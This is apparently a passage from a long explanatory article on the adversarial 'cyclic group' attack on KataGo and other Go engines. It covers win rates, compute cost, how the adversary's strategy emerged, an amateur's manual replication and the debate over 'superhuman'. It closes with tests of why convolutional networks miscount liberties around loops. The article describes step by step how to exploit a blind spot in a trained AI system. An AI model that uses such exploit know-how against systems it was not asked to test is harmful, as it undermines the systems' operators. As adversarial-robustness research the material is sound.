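Black's last chance to save the group came at move 189. Several straightforward moves would have worked, and Black would then have won by a huge margin. Pelrine called them trivial for any human who plays at KataGo's usual level and thought that somebody with a few months' experience might find them. KataGo played elsewhere, and after that nothing could save the group. The game went on for another 109 moves, and White won by 83.5 points.

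### What KataGo predicted while it was losing

KataGo's estimated chance of winning gives little warning of the trap. In most games it loses this way, the estimate stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the loop. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the estimate can stay high for many moves after KataGo can no longer save the position.

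Wang and colleagues measured the error with cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong predictions. If a player gives the actual result a probability of p, the penalty is −ln p. The penalty is about 0.69 for a 50% prediction, whoever wins, and about 4.6 (−ln 0.01) for a player who predicts a 99% chance of winning and then loses. They averaged this penalty turn by turn for KataGo with 1,600 visits. In the games that KataGo lost, the penalty was high for most of the game and fell only near the end. The adversary's estimates were less confident and changed much more slowly.

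KataGo's estimate sometimes swings back and forth before its final drop. In another game on the FAR AI page, KataGo played White and used 4,096 visits. Its estimated chance of winning was 91% at move 248, less than 1% at move 250, and back above 99% by move 254. The estimate fell below 1% again at move 266, returned to 99% at move 268 and dropped for the last time at move 272. The adversary captured the group on the next move and won by 140.5 points.

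A likely explanation for the swings is that the search found the capture on some turns and missed it on others. When it missed, KataGo relied on its network's evaluation that the group was safe. Whatever the cause, anyone using the estimate to tell when KataGo was in trouble would usually find out too late.

### How often the attack works

The table gives results from the July 2023 version of the paper. In every game, the adversary examined 600 positions per move and played against the late-2022 network, with or without the rule that stops that network from passing too early.

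| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Adversary's wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | on | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | on | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | off | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | off | 41 of 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | off | 36 of 50 | 72% |

The results at 4,096 visits matter most because KataGo is far stronger than any person at this setting and the sample is large. The cyclic attack won 973 of 1,000 games, which implies an exploitability of at least about 0.95. The pass attack, by contrast, had stopped working by 32 visits.

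The two rows for 4,096 visits also show that the passing rule didn't cause the weakness, since the adversary did slightly better when KataGo played without it. The rule didn't make KataGo much weaker in general either. The version with the rule won 456 of 1,000 games against the version without it when neither used search, and 461 of 1,000 when each used 2,048 visits.

The results at the highest settings are less precise because each comes from only 50 games. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 91% at one million visits and from about 57% to 84% at ten million. The drop from 82% to 72% could therefore be chance, but the drop from 97.3% is too large for that. An appendix to the paper gives a win rate of 76.7% at ten million visits. To finish these games in a reasonable time, Wang and colleagues ran KataGo's search on 10 parallel threads at one million visits and 1,024 at ten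 million. This tends to make an engine somewhat weaker than it would be with the same number of visits on a single thread.

Even so, few people will ever use KataGo with more than ten million visits per move. That much search takes over an hour on a high-end home computer and is more than 100 times what ELF OpenGo used against professionals.

Press reports from early 2023 used older figures. The abstract of the January version gave a win rate above 77% against superhuman settings. This figure came from 500 games against KataGo with 2,048 visits and no passing rule. The adversary in those games had trained for 498 million steps, compared with 545 million for the one in the table, and only against victims with up to 256 visits. The January version also reported that a longer-trained adversary won 72% of its games at ten million visits, but it played only 25.

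The adversary also won all 50 of its games against a KataGo network that was newer and larger than the late-2022 one and used 200 visits. On boards of different sizes, it set up loops and won only at 12×12 and above. This fits the idea that it won because of the loop itself, rather than through some more general way of confusing KataGo.

### What it cost

Training the strongest version took the equivalent of about 2,223 V100 GPU-days, or roughly six years on a single V100. The team used newer cards, for about 933 GPU-days in all. The attack used more than 100 times as much compute as the pass attack and 14% of the estimated compute used to train KataGo. The estimate for KataGo is a lower bound, so the true share is probably smaller.

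The adversary played about a million training games, less than 2% as many as KataGo had. The computation for its training was a much larger fraction of KataGo's, because its opponents searched so much late in the curriculum and the attackers had to run that search too.

Much of the adversary's training came after the attack already worked. After 750 GPU-days, or 4.7% of the computation used to train KataGo, the adversary won 64.6% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits and the passing rule. After 1,206 GPU-days, or 7.6%, it won 94%. The remaining 1,017 GPU-days raised its win rate by less than two percentage points, although they probably helped more against opponents that searched more deeply.

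Finding the blind spot took much more compute than finding the passing trick, so the earlier belief that a superhuman engine would have no easily found exploits was partly right. Few hobbyists could have paid for the search, but a research group could, and it needed only a fraction of the compute that had gone into making KataGo.

### How the strategy emerged

Nobody had given the adversary any information about loops. To see how its play changed during training, Pelrine reviewed games from about every tenth of the run. At each stage he took five randomly chosen games against each of four victims, all with the passing rule: an early 6-block checkpoint, the 20-block checkpoint from a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, the late-2022 network without search, and the same network with 4,096 visits.

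At first he found no consistent strategy that a person would understand. The adversary soon beat the early checkpoint regularly, and its wins suggested that early versions of KataGo misjudge liberties in many kinds of position. Every adversary win he analysed came from one decisive capture. KataGo never lost simply by playing too cautiously.

By about 220 million training steps, the adversary was regularly giving up most of the board and letting KataGo build one huge group with few liberties. Around this group it left many single stones in atari, along with several ko fights. When the group had two liberties left, KataGo often filled one of them to keep two parts of its position connected, which let the adversary capture everything on the next move. These groups sometimes formed loops but more often did not. The strategy worked well against the two stronger networks when they played without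 search, but almost never against 4,096 visits of search.

The weakest victim, an early checkpoint, was becoming harder to beat at this stage. Pelrine doubted that it judged the danger any better. It made more defensive moves when it was far ahead, including unnecessary captures of stones in atari, and some of these happened to save the large group. Human beginners do the same thing because they can't tell when a defence is necessary. A stronger player skips the unnecessary moves and plays where there are more points to gain, which is normally good Go but here removed an accidental protection.

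From about 270 million steps onwards, the adversary mostly used loops. It did very well against the two stronger networks without search, but struggled against victims using 4,096 visits until nearly 500 million steps. Pelrine explains this by how long the traps took to close, which he measured by counting the moves from the victim's last chance to save the game until the capture of the group. Attacks that succeeded against 4,096 visits seemed to need a gap of at least three moves. Many of the adversary's traps were still shorter than that, often because of ko fights and stones in atari left over from its previous strategy. Towards the end of training it began to build loops with longer gaps, and then it started to beat victims that searched.

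The curriculum probably produced this sequence. Each increase in the victim's search budget made the shortest traps fail, so the adversary was rewarded only for longer ones.

### How much search it takes to find the saving move

The attack wins less often when KataGo searches more, but that doesn't show that KataGo judges loops any better. Part of the effect comes from the attacker, whose predictions of KataGo's replies get worse as KataGo searches more. In January, Wang and colleagues tested an earlier adversary with A-MCTS-R, which takes KataGo's search into account. It won all 90 of its games at every setting they tried, up to 128 visits, whereas the same adversary began to lose some games with A-MCTS-S, which needs less compute.

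The same problem made the final adversary lose some games when KataGo used many more visits. The adversary lost nine of 50 games against KataGo with one million visits, and Pelrine found that it had held a winning position in five of the nine. In each of those five, it had trapped a loop and then let KataGo escape. Wang and colleagues returned to these five positions and gave the adversary a better prediction of KataGo's replies. Simulating just 10 of KataGo's million visits corrected the adversary's mistake in two positions, 100 visits corrected it in three, and 100,000 corrected it in all five. An attacker who used even the smaller of these simulations would probably win more often than in the table above.

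KataGo might also do better with more search because it forms fewer loops in the first place. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who hates mushrooms and so is less likely to eat a poisonous one, even if they are bad at telling poisonous mushrooms from safe ones.

To separate these explanations, they took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits. Pelrine chose games in which the right and wrong moves were fairly clear-cut, and identified the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. They then gave KataGo that position again with more visits and recorded which move it ranked first. Some moves were inconclusive, usually because they made a threat that the opponent had to answer, which only postponed the decision.

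| Visits | Saving move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The top row is no surprise, because the positions came from games in which KataGo had already gone wrong at 1,600 visits. The improvement in the rest of the table must come from KataGo's own search, because this experiment has no adversary whose predictions could get worse and the loop is already on the board. The results are also a useful check on Pelrine's judgment, since KataGo, which would normally beat him easily, eventually agreed with him in eight of the ten positions.

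The sample is small because each position needed a long analysis by hand. It also came from games against the earlier adversary, which had trained only against victims using up to 256 visits. The fully trained adversary's traps were deeper. Pelrine compared 25 of the earlier adversary's wins against a victim using 1,600 visits with 25 of the final adversary's wins against a victim using ten million. The average gap between the last saving move and the capture was 6.36 moves in the first set and 8.36 in the second, a difference that would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time.

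KataGo's network rates the loop as safe until the end is near, so the search has to follow the whole sequence to the capture before it gets a correct evaluation. If there were three plausible moves at each turn, two more turns would multiply the number of sequences by nine. Real search is more selective, but it chooses moves partly using the same network that misjudges the group, so it may spend few of its visits on the sequences that matter.

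The shortest traps show the same relationship. Six of the 25 games against 1,600 visits had a gap of only three moves, while none of the games against ten million visits had a gap of less than five. When Wang and colleagues reran KataGo on these six positions, it found the saving move in two with 50,000 visits and in five with 500,000. It still missed the move in the sixth with one million visits, but found it with 2.5 million.

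The last test used five random games that the final adversary had won against KataGo with one million visits. Pelrine again marked KataGo's last chance to win, and KataGo then had one billion visits to find the right move, around 100 times more than engines typically use in tournaments against each other. It chose a losing move in all five positions. KataGo's search never confirmed that a winning move existed, so that claim rests on Pelrine's analysis. His analysis is easier to check than most judgements about a game between superhuman players, because in these positions a player can follow the liberties of one large group to the end.

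More search is therefore useful to somebody analysing a single important position, for whom 500,000 visits are practical. It can correct the move in that position if the capture is close enough for the search to reach. But the network's evaluation of loops stays as wrong as before, and an adversary can train against the larger search budget until its traps are deep enough to beat it. Wang and colleagues conclude that search alone is unlikely to solve the problem without revolutionary progress in hardware.

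How much search helps varies from one exploit to another. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a later article about attempts to repair KataGo, the engine's developer says that search fixes one blind spot unrelated to loops more easily than it fixes cyclic groups, because that blind spot is only two or three moves deep. Some later attacks with loops also weaken quickly as search increases. FAR AI's *Iterated adversarial training* reports that one of them, against a retrained KataGo, won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. FAR AI's *Positional adversarial training* reports that another still won 65% at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

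### How the adversary plays against everyone else

The adversary is a poor Go player. When its trap fails, it has usually given away most of the board and has no other way to win. FAR AI's *Cyclic attack* includes four sample games in which KataGo, playing at 4,096 or ten million visits, beat the adversary by between 127.5 and 282.5 points on a board with 361 intersections.

Pelrine also examined ten of the adversary's losses against KataGo with 1,600 visits. In all ten, the adversary had built a loop, or a loop with a single stone missing. In four games it could have captured the group at once or on its next turn, but played elsewhere and let KataGo save the stones. It made some of these mistakes because it predicted KataGo's replies badly, and it may be too weak at Go to avoid the others. Its own network may also misjudge loops to some extent. In the other six games KataGo broke out of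 the encirclement, either by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting to another group. KataGo may have detected the danger, but most of its moves were also ones that any player with a large lead might make to finish the game safely.

People can beat the cyclic adversary easily. Tony Wang, the inexperienced team member, won both his games against the strongest version, by 65.5 points as White and 36.5 as Black, according to FAR AI's *Human games*. He had beaten the pass adversary by much more, winning each game by over 250 points.

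Because two games against someone who knew the adversary's strategy are thin evidence, Wang and colleagues also put the adversary on the online server KGS for a month, where anyone could play it. It played more than 2,300 games and settled at a rank of about 17 kyu, the level of a novice. By the usual rule of one handicap stone per rank, it would need around 17 stones for an even game with a 1-dan amateur.

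The adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, as the pass adversary had in its games against people. Wang and colleagues doubt that it would have won many more games with a better model of them, because the attack carries over poorly even to some other versions of KataGo. In January, for example, an adversary that beat the late-2022 network also did well against the 20-block checkpoint but not against the early 6-block one.

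These results form a circle like the pass adversary's, but this time KataGo plays far above the best human, a level at which the spinning-top hypothesis led people to expect very few such circles. No single Elo rating fits the adversary. Its 97.3% win rate against KataGo with 4,096 visits would put it more than 600 points above KataGo, and therefore far above every human professional, but its games against ordinary players on KGS put it at 17 kyu.

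## The attack carries over to other engines and to human players, 2023

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, and its search used KataGo's network to predict any opponent's replies. Wang and colleagues tested it, unchanged, against two other engines, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. Leela Zero is an open-source engine that also follows DeepMind's self-play design. If the adversary could beat them too, the trouble with loops was not limited to KataGo.

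### Games against unfamiliar engines

ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero both played with their final networks at very high search settings. ELF OpenGo used 80,000 playouts per move, the setting at which an earlier ELF network had beaten professionals. Leela Zero, whose final network dates from February 2021, used up to 40,000 visits. At these settings, each engine won most of its games against the KataGo network that the adversary had trained to beat. The KataGo network used 128 visits in those games, roughly the number at which it becomes stronger than the best human.

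The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). The 95% confidence intervals are about 3% to 12% for Leela Zero and about 1% to 8% for ELF.

These win rates are much lower than the 97.3% against KataGo, but even the best human players almost never beat these engines. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a February 2023 post on LessWrong, one of the paper's authors calculated that someone who won 3.5% of their games against the world's top-ranked player, then rated 3828, would be rated about 3245 and rank in the world's top 250. ELF OpenGo is stronger than that player, so the same win rate against it should imply an even higher rating. Yet the adversary ranks at about 17 kyu when it plays people. According to the comment, it won its games against the two engines by capturing loops, so the wins came from the same attack.

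Win rates were lower partly because the adversary's search predicted KataGo's moves, and the new opponents played differently. Wang and colleagues didn't rewrite the search to predict the new opponents because that would have taken a lot of programming, and they weren't sure it would help. In another comment on the LessWrong post, KataGo's developer suggests that engines also differ in the moves they tend to play, which can happen to make a loop easier or harder to set up. He thinks this matters less than the training, and expects that an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF would consistently beat that engine too.

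The low percentages therefore measure how well one particular adversary plays against engines it wasn't trained to beat, not how safe those engines are. One commenter on the post first took the percentages as a sign that only KataGo had a problem, but withdrew the remark after learning that a person had beaten Leela Zero with the same plan.

### How a person learned the attack

Kellin Pelrine, the 6-dan amateur who had analysed the adversary's games for the paper, studied its game records and then played the attack himself. FAR AI says he had no help from any program during the games.

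His plan is broadly the same as the adversary's. He places a small group as bait in an area where the engine is strong, lets the engine's stones close into a loop around it, and surrounds the loop. He has to make the capture unavoidable before the engine reacts, and take enough territory elsewhere that the capture wins him the game.

The LessWrong post turns this into instructions and adds practical advice. The outer ring of stones can be quite loose and doesn't need eyes of its own, as long as the engine's stones can't break through to the rest of the board. When the attacker starts to fill the loop's liberties, the race may look hopeless by an ordinary count, but the post advises continuing anyway. The engine will usually play elsewhere, often choosing the small, slightly slack moves that engines make when their estimated lead is large. The attacker occasionally has to answer a threat but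 can ignore many of the engine's moves.

Pelrine used this plan as White in a game against KataGo with 100,000 visits. By move 36 he had his bait in place in the upper right. By move 95 he had arranged the stones so that KataGo's best local move was to close the loop. This neatly solved the hardest part of the attack by relying on the engine to play well. He completed his outer ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210, when none of its stones in the upper right could escape capture.

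In the game against Leela Zero with 100,000 visits, he took more of a risk. At one point, instead of making a safe move to connect his stones, he extended the encirclement. Leela Zero could then have saved its loop by capturing one of the groups around it, but it didn't do so in time and resigned at move 199.

Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* (2023) describes the method as making a large loop of stones around an opponent's group. It omits the essential detail that the engine's own stones form the loop that causes the error, with the attacker's stones both inside and outside it.

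### Pelrine's results

Most of Pelrine's games were against JBXKata005, a bot on the online server KGS that ran a customised version of KataGo. The bot ranked 9 dan and was the strongest available on the server at the time. Its operators had no connection with the research team.

| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005 | even games on KGS | won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | bot received 3, 5 or 9 handicap stones | won at every handicap |
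| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | won 6 of 9 |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits | won the example game |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits | won the example game |

In the one even game he lost to JBXKata005, he still captured the loop, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win, so the plan has to include territory.

The nine-stone game is the most striking result because Pelrine gave this head start to a bot that would normally beat him in an even game. The handicap also made the attack harder to start, because the bot's extra stones surrounded his bait from the beginning. By move 141 he had encircled the loop, but his ring had many defects, and Wang and colleagues note that the bot could easily have made its group safe or captured some important stones. It did neither and resigned at move 227.

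The two games at 100,000 visits are weaker evidence of how often the attack works, because FAR AI presents only one game against each engine at that setting. One win shows only that the attack is possible. The games do show that the attack isn't limited to one set of weights. Pelrine's game was against a newer KataGo network that the developer had trained for a tournament, which should have been at least as strong as the network the adversary trained against.

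Pelrine did much better against Leela Zero than the adversary had, winning six of his nine games. The comparison isn't exact, because Leela Zero searched about ten times as many positions against the adversary as it did against him, but he also had no network predicting its replies. The adversary's skill was specific to the way KataGo plays. Pelrine had learned the general idea from the adversary's games, so he could adjust when an engine played an unexpected move. He is also far better than the adversary at the rest of the game.

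Someone without access to the victim's network could also carry out such an attack. The program that found the weakness had to run that network on arbitrary positions, but Pelrine needed only the records of that program's games. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could therefore develop an exploit on an engine whose program is public and then use it against one whose program is private.

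### What other players managed

Other people soon confirmed the weakness by hand. Wang and colleagues list independent human wins with the attack against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, a strong Chinese engine.

In February 2023 the team knew of a video on Bilibili that showed two Chinese engines, FineArt and Golaxy, misjudging prepared positions with loops. They said in a comment on the LessWrong post that this didn't prove anyone could create such a position in a real game. The July version of the paper lists FineArt among the engines that people had beaten. The person who posted the video also seems to have beaten KataGo after giving it nine stones, as Pelrine had.

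Ordinary players had more mixed results. On the Online Go Server (OGS) forum, players discussed the research from its early stages in a long thread called *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo With One Simple Trick*. One participant reduced the attack to a few diagrams and concluded that surrounding a loop from inside and outside was easy, but getting KataGo to build the loop was "another question". Another player experimented briefly and got a KataGo bot to give up a very large group, but he still lost the game because he hadn't paid enough attention to the rest of the board.

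A third participant reported winning an even game, but the bot used only 50 playouts per move, probably too few for it to be superhuman. In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a contributor mentioned that a 5-kyu player had reported a success on OGS two months earlier. The link leads to the same OGS thread, so this may be the same game. Later posters in the OGS thread claimed that people were using the trick on another server, Fox, but gave no figures.

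Press coverage made the attack sound easier than this. Engadget wrote that "a decent amateur player" could exploit the weakness, and quoted Pelrine as saying the method was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn. FAR AI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) also calls the strategy simple enough to teach to a human, who can then beat the engines unaided.

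How easily a person can learn the attack depends largely on their skill at Go. Pelrine was one level below the top amateur rank, according to the Financial Times. The LessWrong post compares that level to an international master's in chess, and its answer to how a reader might beat the engine is "You personally probably can't."

Seeing that a loop is in danger takes little experience, as Pelrine remarked about the game he annotated, but creating one is much harder. The attacker has to build an encirclement over dozens of moves against an opponent that plays superbly everywhere else, judge when the capture has become certain, and avoid falling too far behind in the meantime. The forum player who captured the large group had fallen too far behind and still lost the game.

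### What the machine supplied

Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the loop error between KataGo's release in 2019 and their own attack. Pelrine's results came within months of the adversary's.

The adversary had shown that the attack was possible and how it went. It had played about a million training games against KataGo, more than any person could play in a lifetime, and had kept whatever won. Pelrine could replay the complete records of its wins as often as he liked. The records alone would not have been enough, because the adversary's play is full of bad moves that have nothing to do with the trap. It took an expert to tell which moves mattered and to restate them as a plan that works against an engine the adversary had hardly ever beaten. The engines also did not learn from one game to the next, so Pelrine could use the same idea against JBXKata005 in fifteen games.

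KataGo's developer writes in the thread about Pelrine's win that people first noticed the weakness with cyclic groups before 2022, in about 2020 or 2021, although the Financial Times called it "previously unknown". He tested Leela Zero, ELF and, he thinks, MiniGo at the time, and all of them made the same mistake. In luigi's thread *Ars Technica article about go*, he explains that the known problem concerned the "two-headed dragon", a rare shape in which a group loops back to itself and can live without two ordinary eyes. He describes the adversary as the first program automated to play for such positions.

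At least one expert already knew that engines misjudged some rare positions, but regarded this as an oddity, like their trouble with ladders. Nobody had shown that a player could, at will, steer a superhuman engine from an empty board into such a position and win until a program found a way to do it.

Ordinary play was unlikely to reveal the route. The developer estimates that large loops whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games, and that top professional play produces a notable case only once every few years. One participant in the OGS thread had reviewed his games with the same copy of KataGo since February 2020 and had never seen a position like those under discussion.

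Perhaps strong players could have found the attack without a machine. If a group of them had set out to test every odd shape that might confuse an engine, loops would have been reasonable to try, particularly for anyone who had heard about the two-headed dragon. Nobody reported the attack for three years, which is some evidence against this, but weaker than it seems. Most people used KataGo to improve their own play, and few had a reason to spend months trying to beat it when they believed no human could. Even a player who had hit on the right idea might have dropped it after ten losses, because the plan fails completely unless every part of it works, whereas a program in training keeps playing after losses.

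### Is an engine superhuman if a known plan beats it?

After Pelrine's wins, people argued about what "superhuman" could still mean. The LessWrong post took the strongest position, as its title shows. It originally said that Go was "unsolved" again. Commenters objected that a game is solved when somebody has worked out the result of perfect play, which nobody has done for Go. The writer then changed the wording.

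The argument for the title's claim starts with the score. An engine that loses 14 out of 15 games to an amateur, and then loses to him even with a nine-stone head start, is hard to describe as better than all humans. Critics replied that a computer had really won those games, because it had found the plan. The post's writer answered with a comparison to chess. If someone beats Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, by playing a computer's refutation of an opening he likes, the win is theirs, just as it would be if the idea had come from a friend or a book.

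Pelrine had no computer telling him what to play. He couldn't have memorised replies to everything an engine might do, so he had to learn a method from the records that was short enough to remember and general enough to use in positions he had never seen. People would call that method strategy if a human trainer had taught it to him. The writer also doubted that Carlsen has any weakness that a generally poor player could exploit. Carlsen's opponents would probably need to be top grandmasters to exploit whatever a computer found. KataGo, by contrast, misjudged whether a group of stones could survive, which is among the first things a beginner learns.

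The best reply is about how the attackers found the plan. They used KataGo's own training method, a copy of its network and, by early 2023 estimates, between 7% and 14% of the computation used to train it. One commenter, who admired the research, imagined someone training a program over millions of games against a perfect simulator of Carlsen. If the program found a trick and a person then used it against Carlsen, the commenter thought it "pretty borderline" whether that person had beaten him.

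No one can do this to a human player, and people also adapt when they lose. A professional who lost a huge group to an odd-looking encirclement would remember it and defend earlier the next time. Other professionals would hear about it, and the trick would soon stop working. An engine's network doesn't change between games unless somebody retrains it. In the OGS thread, KataGo's developer compares an engine analysing a position to a professional whose memory is erased every half second. The network evaluates each position in the search afresh and can't work out why its last evaluation was wrong.

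Comparing KataGo with a person who learns is therefore a little unfair. A fairer comparison would be with a professional whose memory of each game researchers could erase once it ended. After a million games against him, they might well find a type of position that he reliably misjudges, and a strong amateur might be able to learn from the records how to exploit it.

It is hard to say how likely human professionals are to have similar blind spots. They study one another's games closely and have every incentive to find such gaps, yet nobody has found a trick that lets a much weaker player beat them again and again. This may be a sign that human understanding has no holes of this kind. But professionals have never had a copy of a rival to practise on, so their failure is little evidence of what a machine search would find, and nobody can run such a search on a human to settle the question.

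Much of the disagreement is about whether "KataGo" means a single network or the whole project. A single network doesn't learn from its defeats, but KataGo's developer can add the lost positions to the training games, and he had begun to do so before Pelrine's wins became public. The project therefore responds to a defeat somewhat as a professional would, though it takes months and needs help.

KataGo remains superhuman in the sense that it beats the best human players in ordinary games of Go, and Pelrine's games don't change that. The frozen-opponent argument convincingly explains why the attackers could find the weakness and why the same plan kept working, but it explains the first loss less well. A strong human player meeting this trap for the first time would normally see that the loop was running out of liberties and save it. The argument also gives people who rely on an engine little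 reason to feel safe, because they normally use a frozen copy, and anyone else with a copy can prepare against it for as long as they like.

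## Why the engines misjudge cyclic groups: explanations tested since 2022

Several independently trained engines misjudge loops in the same way, so the cause is probably something they share. By 2023 the two obvious candidates were training by self-play and the convolutional network, a design best known from image recognition that all the engines used, as far as anyone could tell. David Wu, KataGo's developer, proposed an explanation that involves both.

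### How a loop could inflate the count

Wu gave a simple version of his hypothesis in luigi's forum thread. He suggested that a network learns to judge whether a group is safe by doing something like walking along it in every direction, adding up eyes and liberties until the stones run out. If the total is high enough, the network rates the group as alive. This works for a group that branches like a tree, because every branch ends. A large loop has no end, so the walk keeps going round and counts the same liberties on every lap.

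He explained how a convolutional network could come to do this in a comment on *Go has been un-solved* (the first title of the LessWrong post about Pelrine's wins). Each layer of such a network computes new numbers for every point on the board, using the previous layer's numbers at that point and its immediate neighbours. Information therefore travels one point per layer, which Wu compares to a game of telephone. A stone might receive a report of three liberties from its eastern neighbour, add one of its own and report four to its western neighbour. (KataGo also has layers that summarise the whole board, but a summary doesn't tell a stone which liberties belong to its own group.)

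The numbers in this illustration are invented, not measured from KataGo. Sixteen black stones form a square ring, five stones to a side, around some white stones. Black has four liberties, one at the middle of each side. At every layer, each stone passes on the liberties reported to it, plus its own, in both directions. The table gives the total for one corner stone, which has no liberties of its own and adds up the reports from its two neighbours. In the "broken" version, a white stone replaces the black stone at the opposite corner. Black still has the same four liberties, and the white stones inside the ring are still trapped.

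| Layers | Count in the closed ring | Count in the broken ring | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 32 | 16 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose that a black ring has four liberties and the white stones surrounding it have six. Black is losing the race, but a network that counts 16 liberties for the ring will rate it as safe and leave it undefended.

To count liberties correctly, the network would have to track where each liberty came from, or which parts of the loop it had already counted. That is harder to learn, and Wu thinks large loops in real danger of capture are too rare for training to reward it. Small loops, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape and they appear in practically every game.

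One commenter doubted that this fully explained the failure, because KataGo solves ordinary life-and-death problems in which a group has internal liberties. Wu replied that KataGo's success on those problems supports his view, since it fails only when such a group also forms a large loop. He was more than 70% confident that the hypothesis was broadly right, even if some details were wrong.

The details are probably more complicated than a count of liberties. KataGo's code already supplies the network with some liberty counts, but strong players care about how many moves it would take to capture a group, which the network has to estimate itself. Wu gives the example of a group with two liberties, one of which is an eye. If the opponent can't safely fill the other liberty without first making a connecting move, the capture takes three moves.

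Wu found that KataGo misjudges the eyes of a loop in the same way, and he recommends that researchers study eyes first. A group with two eyes is almost always alive whatever surrounds it, so a network that counts one eye twice will rate a doomed group as certainly safe. An inflated liberty count misleads the network less, because even a group with many liberties dies if it has no eyes and the stones around it are permanently safe.

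Wang and colleagues noticed in the adversary's games that KataGo also misjudges some loops with one stone missing. If the network followed only stones that touch, its count would stop at the gap. It may instead treat two stones as connected whenever the opponent can't separate them, as experienced players do.

### Matched pairs of positions

If the hypothesis is right, breaking a loop should remove the error even when the change doesn't affect play. Wu tested this by editing positions that KataGo had misjudged. The error consistently disappeared once the group no longer linked back to itself, even if the stones inside remained trapped.

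Wang and colleagues ran a more careful version of this test and recorded what happened inside the network. They used pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, with the loop closed in one and open in the other. KataGo evaluated each position without search.

| Source of the position | Change within the pair | State of the loop | Difference in a few channels at layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
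| composed by hand | two adjacent stones change colour | doomed | strong |
| a game between one of the researchers and KataGo | one stone changes colour | doomed | strong |
| adapted from a game between the adversary and KataGo | one stone moves by one point | alive | clear but fainter |
| the same game, with the loop already broken | an irrelevant stone moves | broken in both positions | nothing unusual |

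In the composed pair, the score, the best next moves, and the safety and liberties of every group are the same in both positions. In the pair from the researcher's game, the scores differ by at most one point, which doesn't affect who is winning. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions in each pair very differently. This is good evidence that the loop itself triggers the error, because closing it changes almost nothing else that matters.

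The recordings from inside the network are harder to interpret. In the first KataGo network to be attacked, each layer produces 256 channels, and each channel is a 19×19 grid with one number, called an activation, for every point on the board. The activations for a closed loop and a broken one were fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three channels differed across the entire board. The same channels stood out in all three pairs in which the loop changed. Wang and colleagues suggest the difference was fainter for the living loop because that group really was safe.

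They also compared nine versions of the network from different points in KataGo's training: the one first attacked, four earlier ones and four later ones. The last two had been trained on positions with loops. All nine responded to a loop in much the same way up to about layer 11, but the two trained on loops clearly diverged from the others at around layer 21. At layer 26, the newest network differed from the one first attacked mainly in the channels that reacted when a loop was broken. Training on loops had therefore changed the part of the network that responds to them.

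None of this shows that these channels cause the error. KataGo's evaluation changes sharply when a loop closes, so any channel that encodes the network's estimate of who is winning will change too. The layer-26 channels look rather like this, since they changed over the whole board instead of along the loop, and the sign of their activations depended on whose turn it was. The living loop fits this explanation less well, because KataGo was winning in both versions, although its confidence may have changed. Wang and colleagues say the channels may not be the root cause, because the retrained networks begin to differ several layers earlier.

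The control pair can't separate these possibilities, because moving an irrelevant stone shouldn't change the evaluation. A more useful control would be a pair in which one stone reverses the result for a reason unrelated to loops, such as by making a ladder work. If the same channels reacted to that pair, they would have no special connection with loops.

To test causation, researchers could run KataGo on a closed loop, replace the activations in these channels with those from the broken loop, and see whether the evaluation improves. An improvement would show that the error passes through these channels, but not that it starts there. To test Wu's hypothesis, they would need to find where the network stores its count of eyes or liberties and check whether that count keeps growing from layer to layer when a loop is closed.

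Wang and colleagues suggest the layer-26 channels as a place for such interventions. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) does this kind of work on the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. It breaks the network's computation into features that people can interpret, strengthens or weakens those features to trace how they affect one another, and checks the result with targeted interventions. The same approach could in principle show whether a Go network counts round a loop more than once.

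### An engine without convolutions

Researchers can also test an explanation by removing the supposed cause. Members of the team that attacked KataGo first tried convolutional networks with larger windows, so that each layer could combine information from further away. These networks misjudged loops just as badly, but they had learned from KataGo's old self-play games, which contained few loops, so they might have failed whatever their design.

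Tseng, McLean and colleagues ran a cleaner test with a vision transformer in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Its attention mechanism lets any part of the board draw on information from any other part within a single layer, so the network doesn't need to pass a count from stone to stone. Wu had said in 2023 that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

Tseng and colleagues followed KataGo's training recipe but used a 16-layer transformer instead of the convolutional network. It learned only from games against itself, so it couldn't pick up the error from convolutional engines' games. Training took 563 V100 GPU-days, less than 4% of the computation used to train the KataGo network that researchers first attacked.

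The transformer was weaker than KataGo for the same amount of computation per move, but with 32,768 visits its estimated rating was 3877, about level with the strongest professionals. It also ranked among the top players on the KGS server. According to FAR AI's *Vision transformer*, it played three games against professionals with 65,536 visits. It beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan, by 12 points. It lost to Ryan Li, a 4-dan, in a game with the Flying Dagger opening, then beat him by 4 points in a rematch without that opening.

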